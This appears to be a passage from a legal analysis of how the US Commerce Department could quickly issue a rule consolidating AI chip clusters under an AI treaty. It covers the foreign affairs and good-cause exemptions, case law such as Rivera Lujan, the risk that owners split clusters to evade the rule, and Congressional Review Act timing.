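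**Payment.** Compensation is a matter between the US government and American owners, so neither test fits it well. The APA also exempts rules of "procedure, or practice" from notice and comment, which could cover instructions on where and by what date to file a claim. A formula for valuing used processors would go well beyond procedure. Owners also know things relevant to that formula that the agency does not, such as what their chips cost and what they would sell for.

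**Stricter duties.** Suppose the treaty set the threshold at 16 H100s and Commerce chose 8. Commerce would face the same problem the FCC had with the 6 a.m. start, because the agreement would permit the stricter rule but not require it. The government's best authority would be *Mast*, where the exemption covered restrictions the United States had imposed on its own as well as negotiated quotas, but those restrictions applied to imports.

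Measures against evasion are easier to defend. One of the exempt regulations in *Mast* stopped importers from splitting a consignment into small shipments to avoid the quotas. It required full paperwork when textiles arriving for one recipient on the same vessel or vehicle and the same day were worth more than $250 in total. A chip rule that added together the machines an owner had divided among several buildings would work much the same way. The main international textile arrangement committed its members to preventing circumvention, and MIRI's draft similarly forbids splitting a cluster.

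### Treaty, executive agreement or political understanding

A treaty approved by the Senate would give the agency the strongest basis for the exemption, because it would clearly bind the United States. Under DiCarlo's reasoning, the exemption depends on the rule's function, so it would not matter that the power to issue the rule came from a separate implementing statute.

Presidents can also conclude executive agreements, which do not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. Neither the memorandum with Mexico nor the FCC's second agreement with Canada had such a vote. The courts accepted both as support for the exemption but left room for a better-argued challenge. Friendly rejected the objection that the Senate had not ratified the Canadian agreement, partly because the earlier treaty, which the Senate had ratified, let the governments settle differences through diplomatic channels.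 In the truck case, the union argued that the memorandum was a trade agreement that needed Congress's approval. Williams did not decide the question because the union had offered no serious support for its claim. Chip owners facing the loss of their clusters would have a strong reason to develop that argument more fully.

Even with an executive agreement, the agency would also need statutory authority, which the FCC and the highway agency already had. In a later dispute over truck drivers' medical certificates, the D.C. Circuit (2013) held that a generally worded statute does not override an existing international agreement without some further sign that Congress intended it to. That holding could protect a chip agreement from a later law on a subject such as data center ownership, but it would not give Commerce any power over owners that Congress had withheld.

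A political understanding, such as a joint statement that both governments intend to consolidate their chips, would be a much weaker basis for the exemption. It would create no obligation for the United States to breach, so Williams's main reason for applying the exemption would disappear. Migala would count a nonbinding arrangement as evidence of a foreign affairs function, and in *E.B.*, Kelly asked only whether the visa rule was the product of "any agreement" with another country. A court could therefore still find that the rule qualified. But the government would probably need to prove that taking comments would damage relations with a particular country, which is difficult when that country has no right to insist on performance.

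The document's title would not settle whether it was binding. Governments often use memorandums of understanding for commitments they do not regard as binding, yet Williams treated the memorandum with Mexico as a source of obligations. A chip agreement should state that its terms bind the parties.

### When the agreement has to exist

In the Section 301 litigation, the fact that the trade deal with China came after the tariffs counted against the government. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Administrative Procedure Act* reads the decision as suggesting that a rule must either implement an agreement already negotiated or relate to talks under way under explicit statutory authority, though it notes that *Mast* itself did not make this distinction. Even so, an agency that ordered consolidation in the hope of persuading China to agree later would be in roughly USTR's position.

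An agency can start work on a rule before an agreement exists. The FCC opened its talks with Canada only after reaching tentative conclusions about its own rule, and it concluded the agreement before issuing the final version. Commerce could likewise draft a chip rule while diplomats negotiated. It is uncertain whether a rule issued between the treaty's signature and its entry into force would qualify as foreign affairs, because the United States would not yet owe the other parties consolidation. Commerce could reduce the risk by publishing the rule on the day the treaty entered into force, or by making the owners' duties begin only then.

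Whether the other countries comply could also matter. Williams assumed that Mexico was meeting its obligations, because the union had not claimed otherwise. An owner with evidence that China was hiding clusters could argue that the United States no longer had an obligation to carry out. The government could reply that one party's violation does not automatically release the others, especially in a treaty with many members. The government would still be wise to keep a record of what the other countries had done by the date of the rule.

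Changes to the treaty raise the same question of timing. If the head of the technical body made an emergency cut to the threshold from 16 chips to 8, an American amendment that did the same would carry out a current treaty obligation. But if the cut lapsed after 30 days, the treaty's threshold would return to 16. Unless Commerce had written its amendment to expire at the same time, owners of 10 or 12 chips would still have a duty that the treaty no longer required, and Commerce would lose its best argument for having imposed that duty without public comment.

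## The good-cause exception and the risk of evasion

Some provisions of a consolidation rule would probably fall outside the foreign affairs exemption, and a court might refuse to apply the exemption at all. Commerce would then need the good-cause exception, which depends on what would go wrong if it followed the ordinary procedure. The most likely problem is that owners of AI chips would use a comment period to split up or hide their clusters. Courts have accepted a similar argument about oil prices but rejected others about pipelines and asylum, mainly for lack of evidence.

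### The three grounds

An agency has good cause if it finds public comment "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies cited good cause for about three quarters of the major rules they issued without first proposing them from 2003 to 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a House committee wrote while Congress was considering the APA that the exception was not an "escape clause", and courts read it narrowly.

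Public comment is impracticable if it would keep an agency from carrying out its duties on time. In *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. FAA* (1995), the Ninth Circuit let the FAA issue safety rules without prior comment after seven helicopter accidents in nine months.

Comment is unnecessary if the agency has no choice, or if the public has little interest in the matter. In *Metzenbaum v. FERC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit held that taking comments would have been a "futile gesture" because the federal energy regulator had no discretion over the step it took. This ground would not cover an original consolidation rule, because chip owners would have plenty to say about it. It might cover a later amendment that copied a change in the treaty's chip threshold, if the implementing statute left Commerce no discretion.

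Comment is contrary to the public interest if taking comment would itself cause harm. This ground overlaps with impracticability, and agencies often claim both. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit let aviation agencies skip comment on rules for revoking the certificates of foreign pilots they considered security threats. The agencies had acted after the September 11 attacks, and the court accepted that delay could endanger aircraft.

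The court in *Jifry* described good cause as an exception for emergencies and for delays that could cause serious harm. The same court has since rejected weaker claims. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), EPA had skipped comment to spare an engine manufacturer the cost of an emissions standard. The court rejected this because new regulations often cause some company hardship, so accepting hardship as a reason would let agencies claim good cause almost at will. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission had skipped comment because it feared that a fund for captioned telephone calls was paying out too much. The court called this "hardly a crisis" and required "something more than an unsupported assertion".

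Courts have differed over how closely to review an agency's good-cause findings. Under any standard, Commerce would have to show that the comment period itself would cause a particular harm, and citing the general dangers of advanced AI would not be enough.

### When the announcement causes the harm

The main precedent for the evasion argument is the U.S. Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals' *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Dept. of Energy* (1983). Mobil, Exxon, Gulf and Marathon were in a dispute with the government over price controls dating from the 1970s oil crisis. The court accepted that advance notice of price rules could change how sellers behaved. Producers who knew that a higher price was coming could keep their oil off the market until it arrived, and sellers who expected a freeze could rush to raise prices first, so the notice would bring about what the rule was supposed to prevent.

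The court had used the same reasoning about withheld oil in *Nader v. Sawhill* (1975), which concerned an increase in the permitted price of crude. The judges based these decisions on the agencies' market predictions, which they considered reasonable.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2006), the D.C. Circuit adopted the principle that good cause exists when announcing a proposal "could be expected to precipitate activity by affected parties" that would harm the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost that case, which concerned mutual fund boards, but later judges have relied on the court's description of good cause.

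Agencies have had less success with this argument outside price controls. In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Co. v. FERC* (1992), the energy regulator claimed that advance notice of stricter requirements would lead developers to rush through projects that damaged the environment. The D.C. Circuit replied that construction, unlike a price change, is planned well in advance and takes time to carry out. The regulator had no evidence that developers could or would rush to build before the new requirements took effect, and the court would not accept the regulator's expertise in place of evidence.

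The Ninth Circuit also required evidence when the Department of Homeland Security changed asylum procedures without comment, predicting that border crossings would surge during a comment period. In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Biden* (2021), the court observed that advance notice will often, perhaps always, temporarily increase whatever a rule restricts. If that were enough to show good cause, the exception would eliminate the comment requirement. Judge Kelly took the same view in the 2020 asylum case in Washington, where he also rejected the foreign affairs exemption.

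An agency that fears evasion must therefore show that people could act within the comment period and that enough of them would do so to matter. The 2025 trucking case added another difficulty.

### *Rivera Lujan* and the rush for truck licenses

American states issue commercial driving licenses under standards set by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). Some go to "non-domiciled" drivers, mostly foreigners who are in the country lawfully but have their permanent home abroad. On September 29, 2025, FMCSA issued an interim final rule that let foreigners get these licenses only if they held one of three types of work or investor visa. It excluded refugees, asylum seekers and people protected from deportation because they had arrived as children. The rule took effect the same day, and comments were due by November 28.

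FMCSA (2025) gave two main reasons for not taking comments first. One was road safety. The agency had identified at least five fatal crashes that year that involved non-domiciled license holders and killed 12 people. Its audits had also found that states were issuing licenses improperly, including about one in four of those it sampled in California.

The other reason was the announcement effect. FMCSA predicted that a proposal would set off a "concentrated surge" of applications from people trying to get licenses before the rules changed. It pointed to February 2022, when new training requirements for commercial drivers took effect. States issued 235,425 licenses and learner's permits in the three months from December 2021, up from 113,907 in the same months a year earlier. FMCSA added that foreign applicants could apply in any state that offered the licenses. A proposal would have to explain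 which states had weak checks, so applicants would learn where to apply.

This was better evidence than the energy regulator had in *Tennessee Gas*, but it had gaps. The lower figures came from a pandemic winter, which may explain part of the difference. The drivers in 2022 were also responding to a fixed date, whereas a proposed rule might never become final. FMCSA estimated that California could issue more than 1,000 improper licenses a month during a comment period. But California issued about 3,820 non-domiciled licenses and permits in June 2025, and at the existing error rate of about a quarter, 955 of those would be improper. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the existing error rate and gives little evidence of how large a surge would be.

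Drivers, unions and King County, Washington, challenged the rule. On November 13, about six weeks after it took effect, two of three judges suspended it in the D.C. Circuit's *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025), better known as *Rivera Lujan*. They found that the challengers were likely to succeed on three points:

- **Consultation.** The licensing statute required FMCSA to consult the states before setting standards. FMCSA had called this impracticable, but the statute made no exception for that.
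- **Good cause.** FMCSA had conceded in the rule that it lacked "sufficient evidence" of a measurable link between a driver's country of domicile and safety. Its own data suggested that non-domiciled drivers held about 5% of commercial licenses but accounted for about 0.2% of fatal crashes. FMCSA also expected less experienced drivers to replace them, so it had not shown that the rule would make the roads safer overall.
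- **Reasoning.** The same data undermined the rule's safety rationale. FMCSA had also dismissed the cost to drivers who lost their licenses as minimal, while elsewhere in the rule it called the license a "high-value economic credential".

The majority did not mention the surge evidence when it discussed good cause, but its reasoning suggests why that evidence might not have helped. A rush for licenses is an emergency only if the extra drivers are dangerous, and FMCSA had admitted in the rule's cost-benefit analysis that it could not show that they were.

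Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the predicted surge was exactly the kind of emergency that *Chamber of Commerce* described, and that the 2022 figures were more than enough to support the prediction. The challengers disputed whether the training deadline had caused the earlier rush, but she would have deferred to the agency's factual findings unless they were arbitrary. She also thought FMCSA could reasonably treat drivers with unverified foreign records as a danger, and noted that the agency had never presented the five crashes as a complete list. On consultation, she acknowledged that the challengers had plausible arguments but preferred to hear the whole case quickly instead of suspending the rule.

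FMCSA then took the steps it had skipped, consulting the states and reviewing more than 8,000 comments, and issued a final rule on February 13, 2026, with nearly the same restrictions. It also changed its argument, and FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026) gave states' inability to check applicants' driving records abroad as the main safety concern. The agency now attributed 17 fatal crashes and 30 deaths in 2025 to drivers whom the new rule would exclude.

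In *Jorge Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2026), the D.C. Circuit denied the challengers' request for another suspension, again by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote on May 5 that the agency had now followed the procedure and clarified its reasons. The new rationale depended only on states checking foreign drivers as carefully as others, not on foreign drivers being more dangerous. Katsas still called the legal questions "fairly contestable" and agreed to speed up the case.

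The court heard argument on September 15 (Rose 2026, *Trump administration's crackdown on immigrant truckers rolls into appeals court*). The judges questioned whether the agency had justified its safety rationale or had relied too heavily on immigration status (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*). In mid-November the final rule remained in force and the court had not yet decided the challenge (Rahman 2026, *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*). While that challenge is pending, the court has put the case against the interim rule on hold, so it has not finally decided whether FMCSA had good cause.

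The restrictions were out of force for 123 days between the November order and March 16, when the final rule took effect. The same delay to a chip rule would miss MIRI's 120-day deadline even if the government eventually won. Good cause can free an agency from some requirements in other statutes, such as the Congressional Review Act's 60-day delay, but the licensing statute had no such exception to its duty to consult. Under the reasoning of the consultation ruling, if Congress required Commerce to consult states or chip owners before issuing a consolidation rule, and made no exception, Commerce probably could not skip that step by proving that owners would evade the rule.

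### Splitting a cluster during the comment period

Suppose a company has 64 H100s in eight standard servers in one building. Commerce publishes a proposed rule and allows 60 days for comments. The company leaves two servers where they are and moves the other six, in pairs, to three other buildings.

The company now has four groups of 16. None exceeds the treaty's threshold, as long as the groups do not run workloads together or have fast links between them. MIRI's draft forbids splitting a cluster to escape consolidation, but that duty falls on governments. The company would have broken no American law unless the implementing statute had already made the move illegal.

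Moving servers is slower than changing a price but much faster than building a pipeline. A small owner could truck six servers across town in a day, although each new site would need enough power and cooling. An operator with 100,000 chips would have to spread them across 6,250 sites to evade the rule, so splitting is a realistic concern for small clusters but not for the largest ones. A judge might ask why Commerce could not at least have heard from the big operators first. Commerce could answer that a proposal addressed to them would also warn everyone else.

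To persuade a court that owners would probably split their clusters, Commerce would need evidence on several points:

- how long it takes to separate a cluster and get the pieces running again, what it costs, and whether enough suitable sites are available
- how many owners have clusters small enough to split, based on sales records
- what chip buyers did before earlier deadlines, such as the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date
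- why owners would prefer several small groups to one cluster that they could use remotely, after taking compensation into account
- whether Commerce could trace the chips after a move or a resale
- what harm the separated groups could do

Records from after the treaty was signed could be the most persuasive. If data centers reported that customers were removing servers in pairs, or brokers saw sudden demand for small sites, Commerce would be describing events instead of predicting them. The oil cases suggest that a reasonable forecast can be enough, but *Tennessee Gas* and *East Bay* show the risk of relying on one.

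The last item on the list could be the hardest to prove. MIRI's drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training scale the agreement bans. At the same rate, 64 working together would take about six months. Four separate groups of 16 would each need the full two years, so none would be more capable than a cluster the agreement allows. A challenger could use this the way the majority in *Rivera Lujan* used FMCSA's concession, to argue that Commerce feared conduct it had not shown to be dangerous.

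Commerce could reply that the danger is that an owner who had scattered 64 chips could later reconnect them somewhere inspectors did not know about. It could add that widespread splitting in the United States could lead other countries to doubt American compliance, since the treaty would treat deliberate splitting as a violation. Both replies are plausible, but Commerce would need to support the first with technical evidence on how easily owners could reconnect their chips without detection, and the second with evidence from diplomats.

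A challenger could also propose that Commerce take the less drastic step of seeking comments on a rule that applied to any chips that were part of a covered cluster on the day of the proposal, wherever the owner had since moved them. The company with 64 H100s would then gain nothing by splitting them. This would work well for chips with known serial numbers and owners, and Commerce would have to explain why it had not chosen it. It would work badly for chips that Commerce had never located, because it could not use a retroactive rule to find out where they had been.

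A more serious problem for the evasion argument is that the treaty itself would be public. Unless the governments acted in great haste, owners would have read it and perhaps followed the implementing bill through Congress, so they would already know the threshold and the deadline. The harm in the oil cases came from advance notice of a price change, but here owners would have had much of the warning before Commerce did anything. A challenger could fairly ask how much a proposed rule would add to that warning.

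A published proposal might give evaders some useful details. FMCSA argued that its proposal would have pointed applicants to the states with the weakest checks. A chip proposal might similarly reveal which sales records Commerce planned to use, how it would measure links between buildings, or which sites it would inspect first. Sixty more days would also give hesitant owners time to act. Commerce would have a better chance of proving this narrower claim than of proving that secrecy is essential.

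The risk of evasion would justify skipping public comment only on the provisions that owners could evade, including the duties to declare chips, keep clusters intact and move them. Advance notice of the compensation formula would not help owners hide a cluster, so Commerce would need another reason to issue the formula without first proposing it.

### An emergency of the agency's own making

Commerce could also argue that the treaty left it too little time. *New Jersey* and *Asiana* show that a deadline is usually not enough by itself, but courts have accepted deadlines in combination with other problems. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), Congress had ordered the Agriculture Department's nutrition service to write several complex rules in a short time, and only three full-time employees were available. The D.C. Circuit held that the deadline and the lack of staff together were good cause, though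 neither would have been alone. In *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1987), the same court took account of an interim rule's limited duration and the record the agency had already compiled. Commerce could combine the treaty deadline, the risk of evasion and a promise to replace the interim rule quickly.

But an agency cannot claim good cause based on an emergency created by its own delay. In *San Diego Air Sports Center v. FAA* (1989), the Ninth Circuit rejected the FAA's claim of good cause because the agency had waited two years before issuing its emergency rule. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Homeland Security* (2020), a federal trial court in California collected cases in which delays of six to eight months had undermined the agency's claim. A shorter delay may be acceptable. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court did not fault the health department for spending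 two months preparing an emergency rule on COVID-19.

The D.C. Circuit excused a late decision in *Council of Southern Mountains Inc v. J Donovan* (1981). Federal regulations gave coal companies until December 21, 1980, to equip underground miners with devices that supply oxygen after an explosion or fire. On December 5, the Secretary of Labor postponed the requirement for six months without taking comments. The court found good cause in the special circumstances but called the question "very close". Unlike that postponement, a late chip rule would give owners less time.

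The outcome for a chip rule could depend on when the court starts counting the delay. Suppose the United States signed the treaty in January, Congress passed the implementing statute in May, and the treaty entered into force in July, when Commerce issued its rule. A challenger would count six months from signature, which is within the range of delays that have defeated other good-cause claims. The government would count two months from the statute, because Commerce had no power to issue the rule before then. The Supreme Court tolerated a two-month delay in *Biden v. Missouri*.

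The government has the better argument about legal authority, but Commerce could still have used the earlier months to meet with data center operators or, without proposing a rule, ask the public for information about moving chips. If it did neither, a judge would have more reason to blame it for the rush in July.

A challenger could add that the United States had agreed to the 120 days. In two cases from the early 1980s, the D.C. Circuit found good cause when agencies had to prevent serious economic disruption, but in both cases unforeseen court rulings had forced the agencies to act. A government can foresee a deadline in a treaty it negotiated. Commerce could say that other departments had done the negotiating, though a court might not care which part of the executive branch caused the problem.

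The evasion argument could help explain the wait. If publishing a proposal in May would have prompted owners to split their clusters, Commerce had a reason to hold it back until the rule could bind them. The strength of this explanation depends on the evidence of evasion. It is weaker if officials had already described the rule in public, because Commerce could then hardly claim that it had to keep its plans secret from commenters.

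### Waiving the 30-day wait

FMCSA used the same reasons to skip comment and to waive the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, although the waiver needs its own finding under section 553(d)(3). Courts often allow this, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the two requirements have different purposes. Comment lets the public influence the rule, while the 30-day wait gives people time to comply with it.

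Section 553(d)(3) also omits the three grounds. Some courts therefore apply an easier standard, weighing the need for immediate action against fairness to the people who must prepare for the rule. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the Agriculture Department had good cause to skip the 30-day wait for its limits on orange sales, but not to skip notice and comment. A court could likewise accept Commerce's reasons for skipping the wait but strike down the rule because Commerce should have taken comments.

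Immediate effect would be fairer for some parts of a chip rule than for others. An owner needs almost no preparation to obey an order to leave a cluster where it is, and 30 days' warning would give them time to split it. But moving 24 H100s to another company's data center could take weeks of planning. Commerce would have a much easier time defending a rule that froze clusters on publication and set a later deadline for moving them.

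## Preparing and issuing the rule within 120 days

Commerce would need separate justifications for freezing chip clusters in place and for moving them, and it should state both in the rule. It would also have to meet several requirements that no APA exemption removes, the most troublesome being the Congressional Review Act's 60-day delay for major rules.

### Writing the finding

The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency can use the good-cause exception only if it "incorporates" its finding and a brief statement of reasons into the rule. Commerce would therefore need to gather its evidence of evasion before publishing the rule. Courts also generally judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave when it acted, so a better argument from government lawyers after an owner sued would probably not help.

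In *Rajah*, the Second Circuit did not require published reasons for using the foreign affairs exemption. But USTR did not mention the exemption until importers sued over the China tariffs, and two courts counted that against it. Commerce could avoid this problem by adding a paragraph to the rule explaining why the exemption applies.

Each exemption needs its own supporting facts. A diplomatic message in which another country warns that it will keep its chips until the United States acts supports the foreign affairs claim. Records of chip owners suddenly renting small sites support the good-cause claim. The text below illustrates how the findings could fit together in a rule that freezes clusters in place (section 2), requires declarations (section 3), requires relocation (section 4) and provides for inspectors' access (section 5).

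> (a) Sections 2 to 5 carry out Article V of the Agreement, which requires the United States to place every covered chip cluster in a declared facility by (date). They involve a foreign affairs function of the United States, so 5 U.S.C. 553 does not apply.
>
> (b) The Secretary also finds good cause to issue sections 2 and 3 without prior comment, because notice and public procedure would be contrary to the public interest. Since (date), (number) data centers have reported customers removing servers in pairs. An owner can divide a 24-chip cluster in (number) days, and the Department could not trace (share) of the chips afterward.
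>
> (c) The Secretary finds good cause under 5 U.S.C. 553(d)(3) to make sections 2 and 3 effective immediately. Owners need no preparation to leave a cluster in place, and section 3 allows them 30 days to file.
>
> (d) For the reasons in paragraph (b), the Secretary finds under 5 U.S.C. 808(2) that notice and public procedure on sections 2 and 3 are contrary to the public interest.

If a court rejected paragraph (a), Commerce could still defend the freeze and the declarations under paragraph (b). It could not defend relocation that way, because fear of evasion does not justify denying owners the chance to comment on where their chips should go.

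The finding must also agree with the rest of the document. FMCSA damaged its case on truck licenses by conceding elsewhere in the rule that it lacked evidence of a safety link. Similarly, an economist at Commerce might reasonably write in the cost analysis that few owners would split their clusters because compensation would be generous. A challenger would quote that sentence against paragraph (b), so the lawyers who draft the finding should read the cost analysis before publication.

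Some of the best evidence might be classified, such as intercepted messages about plans to hide chips. Commerce could keep the originals in its files and offer them to a judge under seal, but it would also need to print an unclassified summary. The summary could describe the conduct, its rough scale and why it would happen during a comment period, without revealing how the government knew. A sealed declaration could support the printed reasons, but under the good-cause exception it could not replace them, because the statute requires the reasons to appear in the rule.

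Claiming both exemptions gives Commerce a second defense if a court rejects one, and good cause can also let it avoid the Congressional Review Act's delay. The main danger is using the same facts for both. If Commerce argues that owners would hide chips during a comment period, and cites this both as harm to foreign relations and as good cause, a judge may conclude that it has only one argument, and that the argument is about domestic behavior. Commerce could also contradict itself by claiming that comments on relocation are pointless because the treaty has settled everything, then inviting comments on relocation and promising to consider changes. It should specify which choices remain open.

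### White House review, paperwork and small businesses

Under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), agencies submit significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), before publishing them. OIRA was still reviewing rules under the order in July, according to its list of *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). The order excludes rules that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function", but this exclusion does not cover rules on the import or export of non-defense goods. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) repeats both the exclusion and its limit.

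A domestic consolidation rule could therefore avoid OIRA review more easily than an export control on the same chips. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent OIRA a final rule to replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). If Commerce combined consolidation duties and export controls in one document, OIRA would have reason to review at least the export part.

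If OIRA decided that the exclusion did not apply, the review could take up to 90 days. OMB's guidance allows faster review in emergencies and asks agencies to alert OIRA as soon as possible. The presumptive 14- and 28-day deadlines that OMB introduced in 2025 would not apply, because they cover only deregulatory actions, as the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) explains.

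The cost-benefit analysis could take longer than the review. OMB generally expects agencies to estimate costs and benefits even when a statute leaves them little discretion, and to compare the rule with a world in which Congress had not passed the statute. It also requires a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion. Commerce should start this work while diplomats are still negotiating. The President could shorten or waive the review, since it rests on a presidential order, but a poor cost analysis would still give challengers arguments against the rule.

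The chip register needs separate clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Ordinarily, an agency takes comments on a new form for 60 days, then submits it to OMB and takes comments for another 30. Section 3507(j) of title 44 allows emergency clearance if the agency needs the information sooner and the information is essential to its mission. The agency must also show either that an unanticipated event has occurred or that the normal process would probably harm the public, disrupt the collection, or make the agency miss a statutory or court-ordered deadline.

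A treaty deadline is neither statutory nor court-ordered, so Congress could help Commerce qualify for emergency clearance by repeating the 120-day deadline in the implementing statute. Otherwise, Commerce could argue that the ordinary process would disrupt the collection because owners would hide chips while the form was out for comment. Emergency clearance lasts at most 180 days from OMB's receipt of the request, so Commerce would have to begin the ordinary process almost at once to keep collecting updates after that.

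The Regulatory Flexibility Act would apply only if Commerce took comments first, because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* limit the Act to rules with a published proposal. Commerce would then normally have to analyze the rule's effects on small businesses and nonprofits twice, before and after the comments. In an emergency, it could waive the first analysis and postpone the second for up to 180 days.

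### The Congressional Review Act

OIRA also decides which rules are major. OMB's *Guidance on Compliance with the Congressional Review Act* (2024) sets the threshold at $100 million in costs, benefits or transfers in any single year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so compensating the owners of 200 clusters of roughly that size would reach that threshold.

GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the act contains only two exceptions to the 60-day delay, one for good cause and one for certain hunting, fishing and camping rules. An agency that claims only the foreign affairs exemption must therefore wait 60 days, unless it also makes a good-cause finding under section 808(2) or the President intervenes.

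It is uncertain whether Commerce could make that finding without also claiming good cause under the APA. Section 808(2) repeats the wording of the APA's good-cause exception without mentioning section 553. But the act's sponsors wrote soon after its passage that the exception applied only to rules exempt under 553(b)(B) "or an analogous statute". OMB's 1999 guidance left other situations to case-by-case decisions. *Errors and Inconsistencies in GAO's Reports on the Congressional Review Act* (Copeland 2018) recounts this history and criticizes GAO for changing its reading. In March 2018 GAO had counted only good cause for waiving the APA's 30-day wait, contrary to its position in the 1990s. Commerce can avoid this dispute by making each finding separately, as the illustrative text does.

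But the illustrative text does not exempt relocation from the delay. GAO found two major Biden administration rules that claimed good cause for some provisions and set effective dates too early for the rest. Commerce could let the relocation duty take effect later, since owners need time to plan a move anyway.

The President can also end the delay by executive order and written notice to Congress. Section 801(c), in the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, lists four grounds:

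- an imminent threat to health or safety, or another emergency
- the enforcement of criminal laws
- national security
- a statute that implements an international trade agreement

The national security ground would fit, but the trade agreement ground would not, because a chip treaty is not a trade agreement. This route would be most useful for a rule that had already gone through public comment, since Commerce could hardly claim afterward that seeking comment had been impracticable.

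Neither route stops Congress from disapproving the rule. Congress has overturned 42 rules in this way since 1996, according to GAO. The law treats a disapproved rule as if it had never taken effect, and the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form unless a later law allows it. The treaty would still require the United States to consolidate AI chips. Disapproval is unlikely while the President who made the treaty can veto the resolution.

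Delivering the rule also takes planning, because the House and Senate require paper copies and the House requires an ink signature. The 60 days do not start until both chambers have received the rule, which can be days or weeks after the agency sends it. GAO found that 119 of the 462 major rules that agencies issued from January 2021 to January 2025 had effective dates that were too early. All eight rules that the Department of Energy scheduled to take effect 75 days after publication complied, but seven of the nine that it scheduled for 60 or 62 days did not.

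Agencies claimed good cause for 70 of the 462 rules. They cited a statutory deadline in 17 cases and a law that required or authorized an interim final rule without prior comment in 12. GAO did not judge whether the claims were valid, but the figures show that agencies regularly use the kind of statutory language that Congress could put in a chip act.

### GAO's decision on the AI Diffusion Rule

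GAO applied the Congressional Review Act to Commerce in May 2026 despite ECRA's exemption. A year earlier, Commerce had announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule, and Commerce argued that it was only the first step in a rulemaking.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated May 12, accepted that argument for the planned rescission but not for the refusal to enforce. Commerce had already told its staff not to apply the rule to anyone, and that instruction was not provisional. GAO concluded that the instruction was itself a rule, which Commerce had to send to Congress before it could take effect. The instruction did not fall under any of the act's three exclusions, which cover rules for particular parties, rules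 on internal management and personnel, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders.

BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress when the law firm Pillsbury wrote about the decision. Warren had GAO's opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes how Congress can overturn a rule even if the agency never submitted it.

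The decision matters for chips because Commerce might want to soften a fast rule after issuing it. GAO contrasted the AI announcement with the Education Department's 12-month delay of penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued, so GAO had found that the department did not need to submit the policy. By the same reasoning, Commerce could probably delay fines for late declarations. If it announced that it would not apply the relocation duty to universities at all, GAO would be more likely to consider that a new rule.

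Failing to submit a rule to Congress can keep it from taking effect on its stated date. In May 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged in the Federal Register that it had forgotten to send Congress one of its rules, so the rule had not taken effect on the stated date a year earlier.

### Taking some comment without losing the deadline

Commerce could immediately issue an emergency rule that forbids owners to divide, sell or move covered clusters and requires them to declare what they have. On the same day, it would propose the relocation schedule and compensation formula for public comment. The good-cause claim would then cover only the duties that owners could evade during a comment period. Relocation, however, would return to the slower process, with its own White House review and 60-day delay.

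The freeze needs careful timing because the Federal Register's office generally displays a rule for public inspection at least one business day before publishing it, and a small owner could move servers across town in a day. BIS made the AI Diffusion Rule effective on January 13, 2025, two days before publication (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce could similarly make the freeze effective when its text first becomes public.

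A 15-day comment period on the whole rule would be simpler. Executive Order 12866 recommends at least 60 days in most cases, so Commerce should explain the shorter period by citing the treaty deadline. But a proposal without a freeze would warn chip owners before the rule could stop them.

Consulting only the chip owners that the government already knew about would be risky. In October 2020, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent airport operators a plan to make them screen airport workers before letting them into secure areas. It gave the operators 60 days to comment but did not ask anyone else. TSA heard from 170 operators as well as trade groups, nearly all of which raised concerns, and finalized the rule in April 2023 with few substantive changes.

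Chief Judge Srinivasan rejected this procedure in the D.C. Circuit's *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025). TSA had relied on its own regulation, which let it amend an airport's security program after notifying the operator. Srinivasan wrote that an agency "cannot simply rulemake its way out" of the APA. TSA also argued that the public had little to contribute, but the rule directly affected the workers who would be searched, and TSA had not asked for their views. The court vacated the rule but, because of the security risks, left it in effect until TSA adopted a replacement.

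TSA did not claim good cause or any other exemption, and it would have struggled to show urgency after taking more than two years. The ruling therefore does not prevent Commerce from consulting known owners while also relying on an exemption, but it does mean that consultation cannot substitute for an exemption. A data center's staff and the customers who rent its computing power could be in the same position as the airport workers.

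Private meetings with companies could still improve the rule and supply evidence for the good-cause finding, such as how quickly customers can remove servers. Commerce would have to limit what it disclosed, because if it showed a full draft to ten companies, a challenger could ask why showing it to everyone else was dangerous. That objection would be weakest if Commerce met only with operators whose clusters were too large to scatter.

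The State Department took another approach with its exchange visitor program. It accepted comments on a proposed rule for 60 days, then stated in the 2014 final rule that the program was a foreign affairs function and that the comment period was "without prejudice" to that position, according to NAFSA, an association for international educators. Commerce could use similar wording whenever it took voluntary comments. The wording would not prove that the exemption applied, but a court would find it harder to dismiss the claim as something lawyers invented later.

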